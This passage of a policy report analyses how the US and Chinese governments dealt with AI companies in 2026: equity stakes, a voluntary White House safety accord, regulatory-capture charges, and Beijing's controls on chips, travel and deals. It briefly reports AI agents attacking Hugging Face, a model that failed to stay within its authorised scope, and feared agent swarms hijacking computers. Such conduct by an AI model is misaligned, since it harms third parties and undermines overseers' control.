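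Officials held back both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 without owning any shares, so restraint doesn't require ownership. Governments can also be tempted to protect a share price without owning shares, since Trump made his reported promise to Nvidia when the government owned none of it. A small passive stake seems more likely to weaken restraint than to strengthen it, because it gives officials a reason to favor speed but no new power to stop anything. A golden share with a veto over unsafe releases would be better. Its main danger is that officials could use the veto for other purposes, such as making a developer accept military uses it had refused.

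### "National champions" and the export programme

A government can also favour companies without owning them. The Trump administration plans to name more than two dozen firms "national champions". The plan grew out of its programme for selling American AI abroad, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025. Under the order, groups of companies can propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, models, security measures and applications for foreign buyers. The Commerce Department selects the best proposals in consultation with other agencies, and the winners get priority for federal help such as loans, loan guarantees and insurance against political risk.

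The order's stated aim is to spread American technology and make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. Huang and Sacks made a similar argument for selling chips to China. The argument is stronger for sales to countries such as Kenya or Brazil, which are not military rivals and might otherwise choose a Chinese system.

The companies gain customers and cheaper financing, while the government gains influence over what each country gets. The order doesn't require the companies to hand over shares, and they still need export licences. The list has more than two dozen firms, so the government isn't picking a single winner, although a small developer left off it might find it harder to persuade foreign governments. The programme could make it more awkward to delay a new model. If the government has helped sell a foreign ally a package that includes a company's next model,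 a delay would let down the ally as well as the company.

### The five tests

Trump says he asked Intel for its shares, and he started the campaign to restore Huang. Altman proposed the stake in AI developers. Going by who made each proposal, the government was enlisting Intel, while OpenAI was trying to shape policy.

Intel's other shareholders were left with a smaller stake in the company, but its share price has since risen enough to more than make up for that. OpenAI's owners would give up $42.6 billion for goodwill and perhaps for protection, since a government that owns part of a company has more reason to rescue it. Nvidia's shareholders gained immediately, as the shares jumped more than 30 percent on the morning of Huang's return.

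The government prevailed over both boards. Intel gave up the shares Trump wanted, and Nvidia's directors reversed a decision they had announced days earlier. The Nvidia case doesn't fit neatly with the view that governments enlist AI companies, because Trump used his influence to get a result that Huang wanted and investors welcomed. Mutual dependence describes it better, since Trump needed the stock market and the AI boom to hold up, and Nvidia needed to know that Washington would not punish it.

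Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic showed no interest in offering the government shares, and so far no official is known to have penalised them for it. Semafor's reporter speculated that the June export order against Anthropic could become a way of pressing companies for equity, but nobody has produced evidence that it was used that way.

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, and DeHaven expects them to investigate the government's stakes when they take over in January. The persistence test will be informative only if Intel or a later Congress asks the government to sell and the president refuses. Trump has said he could sell the Intel shares slowly, but he has not said when he would start.

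## The companies' call for a slowdown and the White House accord

Since 2024 AI companies have mostly asked Washington for things that would make them money, such as fewer state laws, freer chip exports and military contracts. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic asked for binding rules on themselves, and the government responded with a one-page agreement that no court can enforce.

### What the companies asked for

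The companies' requests followed the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and similar but less severe incidents at other developers, including Anthropic. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). Three days later Anthropic's chief executive wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). His essay linked to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter by AI company employees.

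Anthropic has a commercial reason to listen to worried employees. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of the company's recruits joined because of a responsible practice it was known for.

Besides the Hugging Face attack, Amodei's main reason for wanting a slowdown was that AI systems increasingly help build their own successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's could hijack computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He argued that even an extra year or two would now greatly reduce the risk.

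He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

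The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei did not want to halt training and still supported limits on selling chips to China. Anthropic committed itself only to the first of his three steps, and called on governments to make other frontier developers do the same.

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would adopt the evaluators too. Musk posted "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he also thought research was unlikely to slow. He thought companies could instead hold new capabilities back from the public. That would be a much smaller concession than slowing research, because a developer could keep using an unreleased model to build the next one.

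Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). But Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said that alignment (whether a model reliably does what people intend) could limit how fast the company scales up its models.

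### What the government did

Trump rejected the idea within two days. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Axios, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*). He also said that "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" is the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence" that day. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company agreed to:

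- monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and misbehaviour during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems;
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them as well;
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of oversight.

The accord has no penalties. It also doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose who examines it and how. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

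The promises may still have some legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive the public, and it could argue that promising outside audits and never arranging any is deceptive. The vaguer promises would be harder to enforce this way, since almost any company can claim that its internal controls are robust.

The table compares Amodei's three steps with what the government had done by the end of September.

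| Amodei's proposal | What followed |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access, required by governments | A voluntary promise of an outside auditor or evaluator, with no stated level of access |
| Common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support | Regular meetings between the companies on standards, with no limits on the rate of progress |
| Coordination with China | A channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue |

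Amodei probably had little to do with the third row, though it looks like his biggest success. The United States announced the channel and the dialogue on 25 September, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping and only 13 days after the essay appeared, and governments rarely arrange such things that quickly. Axios (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, gave November as the deadline for the next exchange. The Chinese government called the dialogue simply the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". A channel for reporting incidents could stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway agents for an attack, but it doesn't commit either country to slow down.

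Reuters (2026) reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* that an FTC official confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry concerned AI safety and had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The inquiry therefore can't have been a punishment for the companies' September appeals.

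On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that it also includes Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent. The other leaders Crowell & Moring list are:

- Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC and so also oversees the investigation of the companies;
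- Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had called Anthropic a "hostile party";
- Scott Kupor, the director of the federal personnel office and a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which funded the campaign against California's SB 1047.

The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. *The Task Force Is Real. The Quantum Election Sweep Isn't in the Memo* (The White Rabbit Report, 2026) cites a charter that Politico obtained, under which the Force can extend the deadline and must cover topics including overregulation and standards for models. The inclusion of overregulation suggests that the report won't necessarily recommend binding rules.

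### Developments since October

The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memo of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force's purposes include coordinating prosecutions for misuse of AI and advising on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". It also takes over the work of the department's task force for challenging state AI laws. Prosecutors may have to notify it before they open an AI investigation, bring charges or settle. This gives senior officials a chance to press or drop a case against an AI company.

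In November, Amodei published a second essay proposing a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how far AI may speed up its own development, and measures to pace the frontier. He said Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also opposed broad preemption.

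Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which Crowell & Moring says contains many of the accord's principles, including outside evaluation. As of early December, no federal law required any of the accord's four controls.

### Why binding rules did not follow

The refusal of Meta and Nvidia, two of the most powerful AI companies, needs explaining if AI companies control policy. The simplest explanation is that the companies disagreed. Meta didn't see a need for an industry-wide slowdown. Nvidia sells more chips when developers race to train larger models, so limits on the rate of progress could cost it sales. The accord contains only what all six signatories would accept, and it omits the slowdown that Amodei had wanted most.

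Or perhaps most companies wanted to police themselves, and the accord let them. Crowell & Moring note that many developers already have internal safety teams, so the first two controls may require little new work. Zuckerberg publicly praised the accord as a significant step. Companies that feared stricter laws can cite the president's endorsement of their own controls when legislators propose something tougher. An outside auditor is also a much lighter burden than Senator Sanders's proposal to take half the shares of the largest AI companies. If companies did shape the accord to avoid stricter rules, that would be what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. Drafts showing that companies removed stricter terms would be evidence of this, but no such drafts are public.

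A third explanation is that OpenAI and Anthropic risked very little by asking for regulation. Trump had opposed AI regulation since the start of his term, so they could call for binding rules and be fairly sure that he wouldn't impose any. The appeal could also reassure customers and investors. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a possible sale of shares to the public. OpenAI's support for regulation also looks less firm because its president, Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for the company, helped launch Leading the Future, the super PAC whose first target was the sponsor of a state AI safety law.

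The third explanation fits Anthropic less well than OpenAI. Anthropic had supported stricter rules before, and it had already lost government business by refusing a demand from the same administration. Letting outsiders watch its daily work also risks their finding something embarrassing just before a share sale.

Disagreement between companies seems the best of the three explanations, because company leaders voiced it openly. It also fits the fights over preemption and chip exports, in which officials sided with one group of companies against another.

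### Why the government left companies to police themselves

The accord also fits poorly with the view that governments enlist AI companies. A government drafting companies into its strategy would probably demand something from them, but the six companies did not promise it military access, shares or computing power.

One answer is that the government wanted speed from the companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". A president who thinks that whoever wins AI wins doesn't need to order companies to race when they already are, and he might reasonably leave safety to the engineers who understand the models. But the government has enlisted the companies only if it has changed their behaviour, and in this case they are doing what they would have done anyway.

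The government also kept its other means of control. Three months earlier, Anthropic had learned from an export order that voluntary terms did not protect it. Under the present arrangement, a developer has to guess what the Commerce Department will tolerate. A statute would specify what a developer must do before releasing a model, and the developer could challenge an official who asked for more.

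The administration's general dislike of regulation explains as much as either answer. At the signing, Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The administration had taken this view of AI since its first day, long before it quarreled with Anthropic. The FTC inquiry doesn't fit that view or serve any obvious geopolitical purpose. It looks more like ordinary consumer protection, by an agency whose chairman now also helps lead the Force.

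### Whether the call for a slowdown was an attempt at capture

David Sacks thinks the companies' safety proposals are the real attempt at capture. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article hostile to Anthropic, reports that in August 2026 he attacked a plan for an industry body that would test models before release. He blamed the plan on Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, called it a "DMV for AI", after the US offices that issue driving licences, and predicted that China would win as a result.

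On 13 September Sacks answered Amodei's essay by telling Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post. He argued that the two companies have a duopoly on the most advanced models, so if those models are dangerous, they can stop building them without anyone's permission. He accused them of wanting an exemption from antitrust law, an approval process that would replace liability for harm, and evaluators who would police competitors that aren't at the frontier. He claimed that METR, the nonprofit Amodei had suggested as an evaluator, is too close to Anthropic's investors and staff. Sacks wrote that the companies would earn goodwill if they slowed down by themselves, and that if they didn't, everyone would know that this was "another bid for regulatory capture".

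Part of the charge is economically sound. Suppose hosting evaluators costs a developer $20 million a year. That is about 0.1 percent of the $20 billion in annualised revenue that OpenAI reached in 2025, but 20 percent of the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. A rule requiring both to host evaluators would protect OpenAI from the start-up, as Stigler predicted. A limit on the rate of progress could also preserve the companies' current ranking. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

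Amodei's proposal covers frontier developers, though, so a start-up would be exempt until it caught up. But a developer just below the threshold could still build something dangerous. Whether the rule protected the leading companies would depend on where legislators set the threshold, which Amodei did not specify in his September steps.

Sacks's test can wrongly judge a company insincere, because a company that wants to slow down may still refuse to do so alone. Suppose two developers each earn $10 billion a year, and either would lose $2 billion in sales to the other if it alone delayed its next model by six months. If both delayed, neither would lose those sales. Even if both believe their models are dangerous, each might therefore refuse to delay alone but accept a joint delay.

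Sacks told the two leading companies to agree with each other not to build superintelligence. But antitrust law exists to prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, whatever their motive. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to pace AI. Those suits may fail, but such an agreement would still carry legal risk.

His two positions are also hard to reconcile. If a queue for government approval would let China win, a voluntary slowdown by the two leading companies might too. He could reply that companies can end a voluntary slowdown in a week, while agencies tend to be permanent. That is a reasonable argument about the form of regulation, but it isn't evidence that the people asking for regulation have bad motives.

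Sacks would rather rely on product liability, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. A developer would have to pay for a damaging cyberattack that its model caused, so it would take care to prevent one. This works when the developer can afford the damage. But a developer worth $10 billion that caused $200 billion of damage, which is within Amodei's estimate for a hijacked internet, could pay for at most a twentieth of it. The threat of a lawsuit would deter that developer much less than the danger justified.

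Some evidence would help to decide whether the charge is right:

| Question | Answer that would support the charge | Answer that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Whom would the rules cover? | Small developers far behind the leaders | Only developers of the most capable models |
| What do the companies want in return? | Protection from lawsuits or from competitors | Nothing beyond permission to coordinate on safety |
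| Do they slow down without a rule? | They release models as fast as before | They delay models at real cost |
| What happens if legislators toughen the rule? | The companies withdraw their support | They keep supporting it |

Some evidence bears on the third question. At the end of September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). By Sacks's own test, OpenAI did slow down without waiting for a law, though he could answer that customers wouldn't want such a model anyway. Amodei's opposition to broad preemption is also evidence against the charge, since a company trying to capture regulation would usually prefer one federal rule that it helped write to fifty state rules.

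Sacks has interests too, since he had invested in Meta and xAI, which would both gain if only the two leading companies slowed down. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture also requires an actual shift in policy. Congress has not adopted the rules Sacks objects to, so he has described at most an attempt at capture.

Some critics object that Amodei asks for too little. The blog thezvi argues that Anthropic's standards are still woefully inadequate and that its success pushes other companies to race. If so, the public should worry less about Anthropic using strict rules to shut out competitors than about the whole industry settling for mild ones.

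### The five tests

OpenAI and Anthropic proposed binding rules, but the government adopted a voluntary accord. The accord's use of outside evaluators resembles the first step Amodei proposed, so the companies may have supplied part of its content, but they did not get a law or a limit on the rate of progress.

All six companies gained a presidential endorsement and gave up little for it. Trump could claim to have acted on safety without slowing anything. The public gained promises that may improve safety if the companies keep them, but it has few ways to make sure they do.

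In earlier fights, companies did best when a single sympathetic official could decide. Here that official was Trump, who refused OpenAI and Anthropic when they asked for more, and prevailed. The result suited Meta and Nvidia better. This supports the faction account over the view that the leading developers control Trump.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord. Neither did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, or the executives from AMD and Palantir. None of their companies is known to have suffered for refusing. Officials also did not threaten Anthropic or OpenAI for proposing a slowdown, although they had threatened Anthropic in February for restricting military uses. This is evidence against the view that the government enlisted the companies.

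Federal policy stayed voluntary after OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed mandatory rules, so neither company was keeping it voluntary, though the other signatories may have been. The new Congress will provide a better test if it takes up the FRONTIER Act, because the companies will have to say which binding rules they support, and their lobbyists will have to support those rules in private too.

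## How China directs its own AI companies

The Chinese government has more ways to direct a company than Washington has, and in 2026 it used several of them on AI developers. But those developers also compete for private customers, and they have helped talk regulators out of strict rules. American debates about AI often overlook this and treat Chinese companies as arms of the state, which would make China an example of full enlistment and the American cases mild by comparison.

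The Cairo Review calls this arrangement "state steering" and argues that Beijing can make a private laboratory work like a national asset without owning it. A takeover, it argues, might drive away the engineers who made the laboratory valuable. Much of what outsiders know about this steering comes from unnamed sources, so it matters which acts the government itself has announced.

### Party committees, shareholdings and registration

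The Communist Party's constitution calls for a party branch in any company with at least three party members. ByteDance, which created TikTok and the Doubao chatbot, has had a party committee since 2017. The government also buys small special stakes, often of 1 percent, that come with a board seat. In 2021 a state-backed firm bought such a stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and named one of the subsidiary's three directors. The stake resembles the golden share that the Trump administration received in US Steel.

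No order that an AI company received through a party committee or special share in 2025 or 2026 has become public. The claim that these channels direct model development is an inference from their existence.

State money is easier to trace. In March 2025, funds owned by the cities of Hangzhou and Zhuhai invested about 1.5 billion yuan (roughly $200 million) in the AI developer Zhipu. Chinese cities compete for promising companies, so these investments aren't necessarily part of a plan made in Beijing. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher who testified to the House committee on China in April, puts the central government's new national venture capital fund at $138 billion and says robotics is one of its key targets.

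The government also controls which models reach the public. Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company has to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, which had registered 346 such services by March 2025. Three months later the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the regulator was holding up AI features that Apple planned to launch with Alibaba, because of the trade dispute with the United States. If the report is correct, Alibaba lost business because of a dispute between the two governments.

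### Travel limits on AI staff

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to travel abroad. Its unnamed sources said officials chose people for their importance to the country, not only for their rank or employer (*China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, carried by The Straits Times). By late September the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips, according to Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*. The government has not confirmed either report.

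In July, China's State Council (2026) issued a regulation that lets ministries bar citizens from leaving the country if they have broken export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Officials must give them written reasons and tell them how to challenge the decision, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation, an exception that could easily cover an AI engineer.

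The lawyers Song and Guan conclude that the regulation requires an actual violation, so officials can't use it to keep someone in China merely because of his job. The approval system Bloomberg describes restricts people because of their jobs, so the regulation doesn't confirm the reports. If the reports are accurate, officials must be relying on some other authority. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist quoted in AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), said outsiders would learn the scope of the new power only from actual cases. The regulation took effect on 15 September, and a column by the Japanese company TIMEWELL (2026) had found no reported use of it by 6 November.

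Chinese AI companies may partly welcome limits on travel. The AI researcher Toby Walsh notes in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* that American companies offer salaries of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and an engineer who can't leave China can't easily accept such an offer. But ambitious engineers may move abroad before they become important enough to restrict, and Chinese companies would then lose the people they most want to hire.

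### Which chips to buy

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced that Washington would let it resume H20 sales, the Cyberspace Administration publicly summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the chip. Unnamed sources soon told reporters that officials were also urging Chinese companies not to buy it. Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that Beijing also required companies to get approval for each purchase of the more powerful H200, even after the United States had allowed the sales. Trump said Beijing had refused because "they want to develop their own".

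The government then relented a little. In July 2026 officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s, according to unnamed sources cited in The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). By August ByteDance and Tencent had received 10,000 each, according to a Financial Times report cited in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts each company's American-licensed allowance at up to 100,000 chips and reports that most of them had to stay outside mainland China. If these figures are right, China had let each company import about a tenth of the maximum that the United States allowed it to buy.

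Chinese officials have not published these limits, but in Reuters' *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips*, an Nvidia spokesperson blamed "China's own limits on US imports" as well as American export controls.

Chip guidance is good evidence of enlistment because it limits AI developers' access to computing power they need. Chan reports that Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups, are short of it. The government asks them to accept a worse shortage now so that China will depend less on American suppliers later. That is a reasonable security aim, since Washington had banned the H20 in April 2025 and could ban the next chip.

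Chinese chipmakers gain from the same policy. According to Chan, they supplied 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, and Huawei made about half of those sales. Huawei also coordinates much of the national effort to make advanced chips, so it is well placed to influence the policy that sends it customers. The government may be enlisting ByteDance through a policy that Huawei has steered in its own favor, though nobody has published evidence that Huawei did so.

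The partial approval in July suggests that Beijing gives some weight to the developers' needs. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" without giving up on self-sufficiency.

### The sale of Manus to Meta

Manus makes an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as market research by itself. Its founders started the company in China, then moved its headquarters and most of its operations to Singapore. In December 2025, Meta announced it was buying Manus for about $2 billion. *China blocks Meta’s acquisition of Chinese-founded AI startup Manus* (Liu, 2026) reports that some Chinese social media users called the sale "treacherous".

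The Chinese government opened an inquiry into Meta's purchase of Manus in January. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, announced that the purchase had been prohibited after a security review and that the parties had to undo it. Xinhua's report of the announcement, *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), gives no reasons for the decision. Meta, which had already built Manus into its internal systems, replied that the deal had "complied fully with applicable law".

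Under the review rules described in *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), a foreign buyer must notify the government before taking control of a business in a sensitive field, which includes key technologies. A buyer can have control with far less than half the shares if it gains enough influence over the company's decisions, staff or technology. The review can take up to 105 business days, or longer in special cases, and ends in approval, approval with conditions or prohibition. Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, thinks the Manus decision was the first publicly reported prohibition in AI. He infers that officials disregarded Manus's Singapore address because Chinese engineers had developed the technology in China.

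A person briefed on China's order to block the Manus deal told the Financial Times that it was a warning against similar deals and a way to gain leverage before Trump's summit with Xi, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. The source also thought a completed deal would be hard to unwind, but Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* reports that Manus said on 1 September it was independent again under its founding team.

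Other countries also block foreign takeovers. Zhou compares the review to those of the American committee that screens foreign investments, which can also act on broad security grounds. The pressure on the founders was more unusual. The Financial Times reported in March that Beijing had barred two of them, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving the country during the investigation. The government has not announced those bans.

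### How the 2023 rules became milder

In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for generative AI. The final version, issued in July, required much less of companies.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final rules, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The company must guarantee that it is true and accurate. | The company must take effective measures to make it more so. |
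| Forbidden answers | The company must retrain the model within three months to prevent them. | The company must act promptly, with no fixed deadline. |
| Research and internal use | No explicit exemption | Exempt if the company offers no service to the public in China |
| Penalties | Fines of up to 100,000 yuan | No fines of their own, but existing laws apply |

No developer could have met the first demand, because models learn from more web text than anyone can check. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who has traced how China makes its AI rules, partly attributes the changes to objections from Chinese scholars, policy researchers and companies. Officials had their own reasons to listen, since Chinese developers were well behind OpenAI and the economy was weak. The final rules reduced companies' costs but still required models to uphold "core socialist values",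 so the government did not loosen its political control over what models say.

There is less evidence that companies influenced later rules. The government's 2025 legislative plan left out the comprehensive AI law that earlier plans had listed. This suited the industry, but it doesn't prove that the industry caused it. In 2026 the government moved toward tighter control. Besides the travel regulation, it issued rules on outbound investment that took effect on 1 July, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The Jerusalem Post reports that these rules let the State Council review transfers of assets abroad and order investors to sell shares. They are another obstacle for founders who want to move their companies to Singapore, as Manus did. There is no public sign that companies softened either the travel or the investment rules.

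Sheehan and his colleague Scott Singer argued in 2025 that Beijing loosens its control over AI when it feels economically or technologically weak and tightens it when it feels confident. The events of 2023 and 2026 fit that pattern. If Sheehan and Singer are right, companies persuade officials mainly when officials already want faster growth.

### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI. They want AI used in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and national programmes such as AI Plus aim to spread it there. Spending figures support his claim. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of over $160 billion each. A government determined to win a race to AGI would probably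 try to close that gap by pooling the country's chips in a few laboratories, which Beijing has not done.

Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, says China's AI laboratories compete fiercely. MiniMax earns about 70 percent of its revenue from selling access to its models abroad, and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, earns over 60 percent from installing models on business customers' own computers. He argues that Chinese companies began releasing models for free for commercial reasons, though Americans often see this as a national strategy. Alibaba, for example, wanted cloud customers, and DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers. He also says the government knew little about DeepSeek's advances before they became famous in January 2025. But he accepts that the state can direct companies when it sees a critical national interest, and that it has pushed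 some laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release.

There are good reasons to doubt that Beijing will stay out of a race. Chan himself says that limited access to chips and capital helps explain the emphasis on adoption. A country without the resources to compete has an incentive to say it is pursuing a different goal, and China's plans may change once Huawei can make enough chips. The latest five-year plan already mentions national monitoring and dispatch of computing power, which could be used to concentrate it.

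Those who stress military use add that China's armed forces have long wanted AI for attack and defence, which Chan also accepts. In June 2025 an unnamed senior American official told reporters that DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services, and that procurement records mentioned the company more than 150 times. A year later, the Cairo Review found no evidence that Chinese laboratories had been deeply involved in the military-industrial complex, and contrasted them with Anthropic and OpenAI. The procurement records don't settle the question, because DeepSeek's models are free to download and an army unit can use one without the company's help.

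The two views partly describe different people. Officials can care mostly about factories while DeepSeek's founder cares about AGI, and the army can use what both produce. The Cairo Review lists events that might lead Beijing to take firmer control, including a crisis over Taiwan, an American breakthrough, and an indispensable laboratory that resists guidance. Even then, it predicts that Beijing would tighten licensing and require government access before any seizure. A laboratory's private ownership in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that it would be independent in a war.

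### The five tests

The Chinese government started the Manus review and the travel regulation, and nobody has reported that AI companies asked for either. Companies did help rewrite the 2023 rules, so the proposal test suggests enlistment for the newer measures but not for everything Beijing does.

The chip policy left ByteDance and other developers with less computing power, while Chinese chipmakers gained customers. Meta lost a product it had already started to use. China kept a company it considered important, though founders who can't sell to foreigners may start their next company elsewhere.

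The state won the dispute over Manus outright. It allowed some chip purchases after months of resistance, which looks more like a compromise, although officials set the terms.

Refusing the government can have worse consequences for a Chinese executive than for an American one. Washington threatened Anthropic's revenue, but Amodei could still travel. Xiao and Ji reportedly could not leave China while officials examined their deal.

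The Chinese government has continued to favor Chinese chips even though developers needed Nvidia's, as would be expected if governments enlist AI companies. The 2023 rules fit that explanation less well, because officials changed the draft before it took effect.

### Courts, dissent and elections

Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon in court, but Meta could not do the same in China, where the foreign investment law makes the result of a security review final. American courts can't judge the merits of a president's decision to block a foreign takeover either, so the two countries differ more in the legal recourse they offer when the government punishes a company for something it said or refused to do.

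Amodei also criticised the Pentagon's demands in public while he was still negotiating. Chinese executives have a discouraging precedent for criticising their government publicly. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech, and less than two weeks later the authorities halted the record share sale of his payments company, Ant Group. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not respond when Bloomberg asked about the travel limits on their staff.

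China has no contested national elections, so its AI companies can't fund friendly candidates as Leading the Future does. They have to persuade officials through consultations, sympathetic scholars and city governments that want their investment. Little of this leaves a public record, because China has no equivalent of American lobbying disclosures or the lawsuit through which The Intercept obtained contract documents. Beijing's orders to companies are therefore easier to document than the companies' influence on those orders, which may make Chinese companies look more obedient than they are.

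## What each reading implies for restraining unsafe development

A government may ask too little of AI developers because they have too much influence over it, or because it fears that another country will overtake it. The safety rules can look the same in either case, but the two causes need different remedies. Banning officials from owning AI shares won't ease a government's fear of China, and a treaty with China won't help much if officials are weakening the rules as a favour to companies at home.

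### A model with influence and fear

*Protection for Sale* (Grossman and Helpman, 1994) explains trade policy with a model of a government that cares about both its voters and its donors. Interest groups offer politicians campaign contributions in return for protection, and politicians choose the policy that gives them the best combination of contributions and voters' welfare. They accept some harm to voters if an industry contributes enough.

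The same idea can describe AI safety rules if we add a term for rivalry between countries. That term and all the numbers below are this report's own illustration, not Grossman and Helpman's, and nobody has measured them.

Suppose a government chooses a safety requirement *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (the level that is best for the public). It picks the *s* that makes this sum as large as possible:

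10s − 5s² − 6λs − rs

The first two terms are the public's benefit from the requirement, which grows more slowly as the requirement gets stricter and peaks at 1. The third term is the cost to companies, 6s, multiplied by their influence over the government, λ, which runs from 0 to 1. In the last term, *r* is the harm the government sees in falling behind a rival. It is multiplied by *s* because a stricter requirement slows the country's developers more.

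The sum is largest where making the requirement slightly stricter would neither raise nor lower it. That happens when 10 − 10s − 6λ − r = 0, so the government chooses:

s* = (10 − 6λ − r) / 10

The government chooses 1 when industry has no influence over it and it doesn't fear a rival. The table shows three ways it could end up at 0.4 instead.

| Situation | λ | r | Requirement | After halving λ | After halving r |
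|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure capture | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Pure enlistment | 0 | 6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Some of each | 0.5 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

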